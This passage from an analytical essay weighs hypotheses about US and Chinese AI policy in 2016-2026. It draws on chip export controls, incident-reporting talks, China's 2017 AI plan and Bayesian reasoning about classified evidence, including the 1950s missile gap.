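The dependence version is a reasonable hypothesis if it makes predictions of its own. If dependence was the aim, officials should have wanted to sell many chips cheaply, because a few can't make a whole industry dependent. Instead they limited the quantity, charged a 25% fee and approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. They should also have worried when orders became scarce. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, noted "a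 paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips, and said China was probably many years behind. He gave no sign of seeing this as a failure. This evidence isn't decisive, because officials may have added the cap and the fee only to get the sales past hostile members of Congress, but dependence does not look like the main aim.

Kessler gave a different reason in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. On this view, Chinese money would help American companies stay ahead. That money could have become significant if China had bought all 3.4 million chips, worth $85 billion at the assumed price, but 2.2% of data-centre revenue is too little to help Nvidia's research much.

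The domestic-interests hypothesis is just as easy to fit to any outcome. An analyst can attribute a decision to allow sales to Nvidia's influence, and a ban to the influence of rival companies or hawks in Congress. The analyst should specify in advance which group had influence over the decision and what it wanted.

### A rule in four days

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from advanced chips. The next day Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department. He said his own department, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The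 New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits.

On November 16 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for firms based in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely through data centres abroad.

Security officials had apparently wanted tighter controls for months, yet the department acted four days after the scandal broke. The visible change was in Washington's politics, not China's conduct, so domestic interests best explain the timing. The rule's content fits racing by denial, but it also fits assurance if leaders wanted to limit the damage in case China cheated. Officials probably did not write such a rule from scratch in four days. If they already had a draft, the scandal may only have removed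 an obstacle to issuing it. The dates on earlier drafts would help settle this.

Diplomacy affected the timing too. Trump was about to visit China, and American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

Bessent's remarks also show how unreliable official descriptions of a policy can be. While criticizing the Commerce Department, he said Trump had made it very clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later he said the most advanced chip China could buy was the H200, a newer chip the government had been licensing since January.

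### Talks about accidents

Chip decisions are only indirect evidence about assurance. Talks should be better evidence, because a government that wants mutual restraint has to find out whether its rival would agree. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

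Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that US technology policies were not up for negotiation. This is weak evidence against the assurance hypothesis, because officials might avoid discussing a bargain at a first meeting or want to start from a strong position. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China therefore moved towards an American position after the United States asked it to, which is the kind of response the assurance hypothesis predicts. But the statement did not limit how fast either country could develop AI, and it gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.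 About two weeks later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

The next agreement came in September 2026. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Within a week they had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

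In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. None of the experts VOA interviewed expected comprehensive talks on AI governance.

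Leaders in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock would all want such a channel. Suppose it is worth 0.5 to each state whatever the two of them do. Adding 0.5 to every payoff makes both states better off without changing either state's best choice. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both continued to build missiles.

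A channel could even make racing more attractive. If accidents happen mainly when both states race, the channel might raise the payoff from mutual racing in the stag hunt from 2 to 3. A government would then hold back only if it thought the rival was at least 75% likely to do the same, up from 67%. But regular contact might build trust. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

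Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda before the next summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange comes closer to restraint, since governments that know how to test their own models could later agree to test each other's. But it doesn't commit either side to delaying a model that fails its tests.

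Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He called this a major achievement of the trip. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A signed text would be much better evidence of what they agreed than Bessent's interview.

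Bessent also said that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He was separating safeguards on military use from restraint in development, and only restraint would be direct evidence that a government was in a stag hunt.

### Trump and the "brakes"

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. Trump replied to reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 14 China's foreign ministry described the American discussion as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The two refusals came so close together that neither looks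 like a response to the other. A leader whose choice depended on China's would have had a reason to ask Beijing before answering.

Ten days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. His stated preference fits racing better than assurance, because he did not make it depend on China's. His claim about China fits both models, since it may mean that he expected China to race.

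On September 26, after the summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and that the country would keep it that way. He may have been giving his own reason for refusing or telling reporters what he thought motivated his critics. Either way, he said he wanted to keep the lead, and he didn't say that China would cheat.

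He also compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a president who thinks that whoever wins with AI wins and that the danger is a hoax would race regardless of what China did. But these were remarks to reporters, and at the November summit he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed care.

His speech there is the best evidence of what kind of racer he might be. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation or anything else that might control or restrain AI. Such a blanket objection fits deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma, because it rules out even a binding treaty. However, a leader who thinks no treaty could bind China might say the same thing.

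Suppose a historian judges Trump's refusals to be three times as likely under racing as under assurance. If the historian started from even odds, the probability of racing would rise to 75%. But Trump claims to be winning at many things, and he has made trade deals with China while doing so. If such talk is weak evidence of what he would accept in private, the ratio might be only 1.5 and the probability 60%. The historian can't simply multiply these odds by those for the October 2022 rule, because a different president made that decision.

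The refusals count against one version of the domestic-interests hypothesis, in which the government simply does what leading AI developers want. If that were true, it should have taken up their call for a slowdown. Other firms could still have had more influence, including chip makers, which have little reason to want a slowdown.

The companies' proposal is ambiguous too. If both countries slowed down, the leader would probably stay ahead, and some people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. A government that only wanted to stay ahead could have accepted, so the US government's refusal suggests that it wanted a larger lead, valued faster progress for its own sake or doubted that China would comply.

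### Offers, requests and responses

Neither government publicly offered to slow its AI development if the other proved that it was doing the same, or publicly asked for inspections of the other's training runs. Xi repeatedly called for human control of AI, but that is compatible with developing it as fast as possible, and his government had dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

The two governments responded to each other on narrower subjects, such as nuclear weapons and incident reports. On the pace of development, Trump's position did not visibly change after Xi's remarks. This is only moderate evidence against the assurance model for the United States in 2026, because Xi did not offer a slowdown, so we can't tell how Trump would have responded to one. There may also have been private proposals. Others in the government may not share Trump's views, since the Los Angeles Times describes his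 team as divided over regulation and Bessent as favouring modest, voluntary guardrails.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. A researcher can guard against stretching a hypothesis to fit these events by writing down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts.

| Possible event | Would favour | Reason |
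|---|---|---|
| Either government proposes checks on the other's training of new models | Assurance | Leaders determined to race would gain little from mutual inspections |
| The United States drops the fee and the cap because Chinese orders are low | Racing by dependence | Leaders who wanted dependence would try to revive sales |
| The United States stops licensing the H200 with no scandal or pressure from Congress | Racing by denial | Leaders would be giving up revenue to slow China down |
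| The United States licenses better chips in return for minerals or farm purchases | Trade bargaining | Leaders would be treating chips as one more export |

Inspections would be the most informative of these if the government proposing them also offered to open its own laboratories. A researcher would learn very little from another joint statement about keeping humans in control, because all of the hypotheses predict one.

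## Evidence on China's decisions

Testing a two-player model requires evidence on both players, but most English-language work traces only Washington's decisions. Kot's thesis, for instance, leaves out how Chinese officials saw the United States. Much of the imbalance is due to limited access to Chinese evidence. Beijing doesn't publish minutes of its leaders' meetings, and retired Chinese officials rarely talk candidly to foreigners about recent decisions. But it publishes many plans, speeches and budgets, and Chinese advisers write about AI policy in academic journals, some of them in English.

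### Whose view a text represents

| Source | Authority | What it can show | What it usually hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan issued by the State Council, China's cabinet | Very high | Agreed priorities, deadlines and the ministry in charge | Who wanted what, and who objected |
| Read-out of a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership | Very high | What the party leader wants officials to hear | The expert's lecture and any argument about it |
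| Leader's speech | Very high | The official line on a given date | Private conditions, and edits made before publication |
| Budgets and procurement notices | Official, but not written to persuade | What agencies paid for, and when | Motives and secret programmes |
| Article by a policy adviser | Low | Arguments that leaders may have heard | Whether leaders accepted them |
| Article by a military scholar | Low | How officers discuss future wars | Whether commanders or party leaders agree |

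*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) explains how Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, ranks official comment by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in the People's Daily ranks high because it represents the view of the party's Central Committee. The Global Times belongs to the same newspaper group, but it is a commercial paper and its editorials don't have that authority, although foreign reporters often quote them as China's view.

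Analysts disagree about the middle of the scale. People's Daily runs columns signed "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China". Michael Swaine, who published Miller's ranking, first treated these columns as quasi-authoritative but later called them at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The speaker can also matter more than the outlet. For example, Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese website, carried an interview by the state news agency Xinhua with Wang Zhigang of the science ministry, and the interview's authority comes from Wang's position.

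A text with high authority may still be weak evidence of anyone's beliefs. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) observe in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that some passages of the State Council's 2017 AI plan were clearly included to placate a bureaucracy that needed consensus. An adviser writing alone has less need to please every ministry, but a researcher who relies on that adviser has to show that somebody with power agreed. Low-ranking outlets are also useful. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss reads them for signs of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow, and an article that censors delete probably went beyond what the government would tolerate.

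Much of this material is available in English. CSIS publishes translations of Politburo read-outs and ministry documents, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) covers the whole AI plan. Researchers still need the Chinese text when an argument depends on the exact meaning of a word.

### AlphaGo, the White House and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go master Lee Sedol four games to one. Sixteen months later the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.

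According to a popular account, the match led to the plan. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two professors who had advised the government said the match had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* repeats the claim but takes it from the Times, so it isn't independent evidence. The professors were well placed to know, though they worked in a field that stood to gain from the plan.

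Another account credits the White House, which published two papers on AI policy and research in October 2016 and one on the economy that December. The order of events helps test both accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy lists AI as a priority |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
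| Summer 2016 | China lists 15 major science projects to 2030, none of them on AI as such |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first two papers |
| December 2016 | The engineer Pan Yunhe publishes his case for "AI 2.0" |
| Early 2017 | China adds AI to the projects for 2030 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top Chinese player |
| July 8, 2017 | The State Council signs the AI plan, which it publishes on July 20 |

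The strongest version of the AlphaGo claim, that the match gave China its AI policy, fails a hoop test. A policy proposal in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* (2016), written soon after the match, refers to two earlier policies, Internet Plus and Made in China 2025. The latter is a 2015 industrial plan whose main goal, smart manufacturing, depends partly on AI. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had asked for a national AI project called "China Brain" in March 2015. The ministries' plan of May 2016, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, came only two months after the match and carried out the 2015 Internet Plus policy.

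The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that the match persuaded leaders to give AI its own strategy. The list of 15 science projects is some evidence against it, because the list came out months after the match and included brain science, big data and smart manufacturing but no AI project. According to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, AI joined the programme only in 2017, which fits the influence of the White House papers better than that of the match. But China Daily's *China to launch all 15 big science projects this year* (2017) says only that planning began in 2016. If officials had settled the list before the match in March, the absence of AI from it is not evidence about the match's effect.

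The match against Ke Jie came too late to have started China's AI planning. AI was already among the projects for 2030 by then, and on June 29, about a month later, science minister Wan Gang said the national strategy would be out soon, according to Ma and Zhang's *China intending to take lead with national AI plan* (2017).

### Who wrote the plan, and when

The most useful date would be when drafting began, but it is hard to establish. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe themselves as experts who took part in various stages of the plan, which they date "2015–2030". If work began in 2015, AlphaGo cannot have prompted it, but the dates may only mark the period they think the policy covers. They also acknowledge a consulting project at the Chinese Academy of Engineering called "AI 2.0 in China". The papers that set up that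 project, if dated, would be better evidence than recollections of whether it began before or after AlphaGo's March 2016 match.

The content of the plan offers better evidence. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan, a member of the academy, argued for five lines of research: big-data intelligence, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, systems that combine people with machines, and autonomous systems. The State Council's text (2017) lists the same five in its opening section. Pan's summary of the plan's research goals in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (2018) adds only brain-like and quantum computing. Such a close match would be very surprising if officials had drawn the plan from American papers. The match shows where the technical programme came from, but not why leaders adopted it.

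Pan's own reasons were mostly domestic. His 2016 article mentions AlphaGo as one breakthrough among several and spends far more space on sensors, data, cities and factories. The editorial *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017), published early that year, mentions neither AlphaGo nor any American strategy. But Pan was writing for engineers and may have made a different case to politicians.

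The science ministry led the work on the plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* attributes this role to the ministry's experience with earlier AI research programmes. In November 2017 the ministry formed an advisory committee under Pan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members, five of them from industry. The committee is weak evidence about how the plan was drafted because it met after the plan was published.

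Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo, Graham Webster and Elsa Kania translated the plan together but interpret it in three different ways. Creemers sees a product of central planning aimed at domestic problems, such as health costs in an ageing population, and warns against treating it as a bid for world domination. Triolo and Webster think the science ministry drove the plan to stay relevant as its influence waned. Kania stresses international competition and the military.

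Triolo and Webster's reading applies the domestic-interests hypothesis to China, and the plan gives it some support, since it creates an office inside the ministry to promote the plan. Kania can point to the plan's opening, which calls AI a new focus of international competition and says that the main developed countries are rushing out their own plans. But a ministry that wanted money would have opened with the same sentence. The plan's drafting history could distinguish the two readings if it showed whether the ministry proposed the plan and then cited the foreign threat, or was responding to a request from leaders who were already worried.

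The most plausible account is that engineers and officials had a programme ready, and that AlphaGo and the White House papers helped them win support for it. This is little evidence of which game Chinese leaders thought they were in. The plan's goal of a "first-mover advantage" sounds like racing, but a country that is behind has to speed up whether it wants to lead or only to avoid dependence. In 2017 nobody had offered Beijing mutual restraint, so its leaders had no occasion to rank it against other outcomes.

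### Chip self-reliance before and after 2022

Critics of the American chip controls of October 2022 often say that the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry. Defenders reply that China was already doing so. Both could be right, because the controls may have led China to speed up a policy it had adopted for other reasons.

China's policy of developing its own chip industry predates the controls, so they did not create it. China issued national guidelines for the industry in June 2014 and set up a state investment fund, the Big Fund, that September. Made in China 2025 called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and key materials by 2025. In 2017 Wang Zhigang listed high-end chips among the areas where China was far behind, and Creemers wrote that Beijing saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk.

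Whether the controls accelerated the policy is a harder question. The Big Fund's three phases give a rough measure.

| Phase | Established | Registered capital (billion yuan) | Increase on previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | September 2014 | 138.7 | |
| Two | October 2019 | 204.2 | 47% |
| Three | May 2024 | 344.0 | 68% |

If the third phase had exceeded the second by the same 47%, it would have had about 301 billion yuan. It had 344 billion, which is 14% more. On this measure, the controls made at most a modest difference.

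Only the first phase shows what Beijing would spend without American pressure, so the second phase is a flawed baseline. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which had to stop most of its operations until the two sides settled. Huawei's listing followed in May 2019. Part of the 47% may therefore be a response to these earlier measures, in which case the calculation understates the effect of American pressure over the whole period.

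However, in the summer of 2022 party investigators opened corruption cases against several people who ran the Big Fund, so without the controls its next phase might have been smaller or later. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the controls, and Kot notes that some analysts date the Chinese rush into frontier models from its release. A surge of investment in AI chips in 2023 could be a response to the controls or to demand for chatbots, and its timing is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

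The US export controls probably had their clearest effect on buyers. Until 2022, Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve a worse one. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers that a decade of subsidies had not. Purchase orders and board minutes from those companies would test this better than the size of a state fund, which reflects what the government wanted rather than how firms responded.

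### Turning down Nvidia

When the United States loosened its export controls on chips, it created something close to an experiment on why China was making its own. If China was making chips only because it couldn't buy them, it should have bought them once it could.

Beijing instead discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip designed for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported first that Chinese customs officials were refusing the H200, then that Beijing had approved a batch for a few large companies. The discouragement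 continued, and by November the American treasury secretary was remarking on how few orders there were.

So self-reliance had become an aim in itself, but it is unclear whether the controls made it one. Beijing had not told companies to avoid Nvidia when its chips were freely available, which suggests that Chinese leaders stopped trusting the supply because of the controls. But in 2021 Chinese alternatives were also much weaker, and a government that always meant to replace Nvidia would have waited until it had something to replace it with. If anyone publishes the guidance, the reasons officials gave in it may show which explanation is right. Concern about another cut-off would support the first, while confidence in the progress of Chinese chips would support the second.

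Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips or protecting Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. The approvals in January are some evidence against the view that Beijing simply wanted independence, because officials seem to have been balancing the needs of AI companies against those of chipmakers.

The refusals help test the game models because they meant giving up computing power. A government that expected superintelligence soon, and expected the first state to reach it to win everything, would take every chip it could get. Suppose a historian gives the refusals a probability of 0.1 under such a sprint and 0.6 under a long industrial contest in which leaders still want a lead. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the long contest rises to 86%. The refusals add little support for the assurance model, since leaders who wanted mutual restraint had no special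 reason to refuse chips, and nobody in Beijing presented the refusals as restraint.

### Proposals for governing AI

Chinese leaders talked a good deal about AI safety in 2025 and 2026. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. At the same session he called for self-reliance and a concentrated effort on high-end chips. In July Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi's calls for human control and the incident channel with Washington followed in 2026.

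These statements have the highest authority by Miller's standard, and there is no reason to doubt that they are policy. They are weak evidence for the assurance hypothesis because the other hypotheses also predict them. Li complained that chips were in short supply and warned against AI becoming a game for a few countries and companies. A state that was behind and wanted to win would propose an organisation that shared technology and made export controls look bad. A foreign ministry seeking support among developing countries would do the same. If the probability of the proposals is 0.9 under assurance and 0.8 under racing, observing them raises the probability of assurance from 50% to 53%.

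The Chinese word usually translated as "safety", *anquan*, also means "security". The 2017 plan already called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Triolo and Webster praised its attention to laws and ethics as unusually foresighted, while Kania stressed its plans to use AI for public security and to monitor threats. An official who asks for *anquan* may be worried about foreign chips, political unrest or a system that escapes human control. Only the last worry gives a government a reason to want its rival to slow down.

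Texts written for Chinese developers are more helpful, since they are less likely to be written to impress foreigners. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks. This is evidence that people inside the system take the danger seriously, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues that concern can move a government from racing to assurance. But the framework is guidance from technical experts who rank far below the Politburo. A researcher would want to find the same risk in a document that sets budgets.

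Advisers may pass such concerns on to senior officials. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a lecture that the scientist Tan Tieniu gave to the standing committee of China's legislature in 2018. The lecture begins with the history of AI and then lists countries with national AI strategies, starting with the United States. It shows how an expert framed the subject for senior politicians, but not what they concluded. Because Tan spoke after the 2017 plan, the lecture can't help explain the decision to adopt that plan.

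The foreign ministry's dismissal of the American calls for a slowdown may be the most informative Chinese statement of 2026. It is limited evidence, because those calls came from companies and a spokesperson answering reporters would not reveal a private approach. It is still stronger evidence than another speech in favour of cooperation, because a government seeking restraint could easily have said something else.

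## Classified and recent decisions: what missing evidence can show

The best evidence about either government's AI policy would be a private record of what its leaders would do if the rival stopped. Neither Washington nor Beijing has released one. How much the lack of one counts against the assurance hypothesis depends on how likely such a record would be to become public if it existed.

### A document nobody has seen

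Let a₁ be the probability that a document exists if one hypothesis is true, a₂ the probability that it exists if a rival hypothesis is true, and r the probability that it would be public by now if it existed. The document is both real and public with probability r·a₁ under the first hypothesis and r·a₂ under the second. The likelihood ratio for not seeing it is therefore:

(1 − r·a₁) / (1 − r·a₂)

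Suppose the document is a cabinet paper on whether inspectors could catch a rival cheating on an AI pause. Under assurance, leaders would stop if the rival did, so they would almost certainly have asked for such a paper, and a₁ is 0.9. Under racing, leaders would want the lead whatever the rival did, so they would seldom have asked for one, and a₂ is 0.2.

| Chance that an existing paper would be public (r) | Ratio if nobody has seen it | Probability of assurance, from even odds |
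|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 49% |

In a nearly complete archive, the paper's absence is strong evidence against the assurance hypothesis. When r is 0.05, its absence lowers the hypothesis's probability by only one percentage point. A hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to stay plausible, is therefore very weak when it depends on secret papers.

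Secrecy doesn't weaken the evidence from finding a document in the same way. If r is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels out, and finding the paper gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, however rarely such papers are released. Searching for a document is therefore worthwhile even when failing to find it would provide almost no evidence.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence, contrary to what Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. If people look for something that would be more likely to turn up if a hypothesis were true, and don't find it, the hypothesis becomes less probable. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless nobody looked or a friend staying there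 always covers up the tracks. A classification system covers up evidence as the friend does, and r is the share it misses. The value of r determines how much the probability should fall, which Stephens doesn't specify.

These probabilities can be easier to estimate in steps. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a method by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, who multiplies the chances that an author noticed an event, that the author recorded it and that the record survived. If each is 0.9, an author's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, it rises only to 59%. Milstead doubles the number of steps for the early bishop Papias, because the argument depends on what a later historian, Eusebius, reported about Papias's writings. With six steps at 0.6 each, silence raises the probability only from 50% to about 51%. A researcher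 who knows a cabinet debate only through a journalist's book faces much the same problem.

Governments are recording their deliberations less reliably. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete themselves. The public learned of the discussion because someone had added a journalist to the group by mistake.

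Twenty missing papers may be no more informative than one, because a single classification decision often covers a whole file. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of release, the absence of all twenty would give a ratio of about 0.49. If there is instead a 5% chance that the government opens the whole file and a 95% chance that it opens none of it, the ratio is above 0.999. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating similar information from similar sources as one piece of evidence, and researchers should do the same with papers that are missing for the same reason.

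Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to ask whether the people a theory describes would have wanted to leave traces. If the theory implies that they had a reason to hide their motives, missing evidence need not count against it. Leaders who would accept a pause, for example, might avoid writing that down to protect their negotiating position. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also recommend indirect tests that use evidence from outside the case. A researcher could study how the same officials behaved in an earlier arms negotiation whose records are open, though this helps only if they thought about AI in the same way.

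### Selective release

Governments also choose what to publish. Suppose a government that feared its rival would publish a warning about the rival's AI programme with probability 0.9. A government serving domestic firms would need a justification too, and might publish the same warning with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the warning raises the probability that the government feared its rival from 50% to 56%.

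A batch of released papers can be more misleading. Suppose nine in ten papers in the fearful government's file concern security, compared with half of those in the other government's file. If five papers picked at random were all on security, they would favour fear by about 19 to 1. But if officials chose five security papers to release and withheld the rest, the ratio would be 1 to 1, provided either government would have had at least five such papers.

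Differences in the chance of release can even reverse which model a document supports. In the earlier example, r was the same for both kinds of leader. But leaders who sincerely wanted a pause might hide their paper on inspections, giving it a 5% chance of becoming public, while leaders who wanted the lead might have commissioned theirs partly for show, giving it a 50% chance. The probability of seeing the paper would then be 0.045 under assurance and 0.1 under racing, so finding it would favour racing by more than 2 to 1.

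The researcher therefore needs to know who decided to make the document public. A committee chairman in Congress released the records of Nvidia's H200 licences in November 2026, about six months after the approvals they list, for his own reasons rather than the Commerce Department's.

Court filings are useful for the same reason, since an opposing party can request documents and a judge can order their release. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This resembles the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who no longer expects the others to cooperate, although Altman was also pitching a new laboratory. Lawsuits cover only what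 the parties dispute, and governments can often keep security papers out of court.

Budgets are harder to shape for an audience because agencies need the money, but secret programmes may appear in them only as a total. Testimony under oath exposes officials to hostile questions, but the most important testimony may be given in closed session, and a truthful witness can still repeat a mistaken estimate.

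### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Two Cold War cases help test how far public evidence can mislead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first satellites. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production of ICBMs had begun. That year the US defence secretary testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. By 1960 the American press was crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of working launchers and the United States with none, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection by an American intelligence official.

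An outside analyst would have had good reason to believe in the missile gap. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, notes that President Eisenhower's spokesmen generally conceded it and denied only that it left the United States unable to deter an attack. Critics and defenders of the administration seemed to confirm each other, but both relied on intelligence estimates. The analyst would probably have concluded that the Soviet Union was racing as fast as it could and that the United States was trying to catch up.

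*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a history that the CIA released in 2011, gives the secret forecasts of launcher numbers and the true numbers.

| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 (for that month) | 75 to 125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

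The September figures come from the estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers that summer. On either count, there was no missile gap. Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, and Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

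Public evidence was therefore badly wrong about Soviet missiles, but it was a better guide to American beliefs. Even the secret forecast of February 1960 was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961, so many officials who spoke of a Soviet lead were probably sincere. It is harder to tell whether John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in 1960, was sincere. The Arms Control Association cites research finding that he preferred the Air Force's higher numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and the issue could win Kennedy votes.

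Intelligence agencies disagreed in 1960 about what missing evidence showed. That spring, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. The August estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, again reported no positively identified operational site. Most agencies thought they had too little direct evidence to judge the programme's scale. The Army's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the failure to find sites was important evidence and that disregarding it led to overestimation.

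The formula helps explain why the Army's argument had merit. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so r was low for any one site. But a large programme needed many sites. If 160 launchers required 20 complexes of eight, and each complex had an independent 10% chance of showing up in photographs, the chance of missing all of them would be only 12%. Unlike papers in a locked file, sites hundreds of miles apart don't all stay hidden for the same reason. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, also calculated that a substantial force would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could explain away the missing sites, but not the missing signs of such a large effort.

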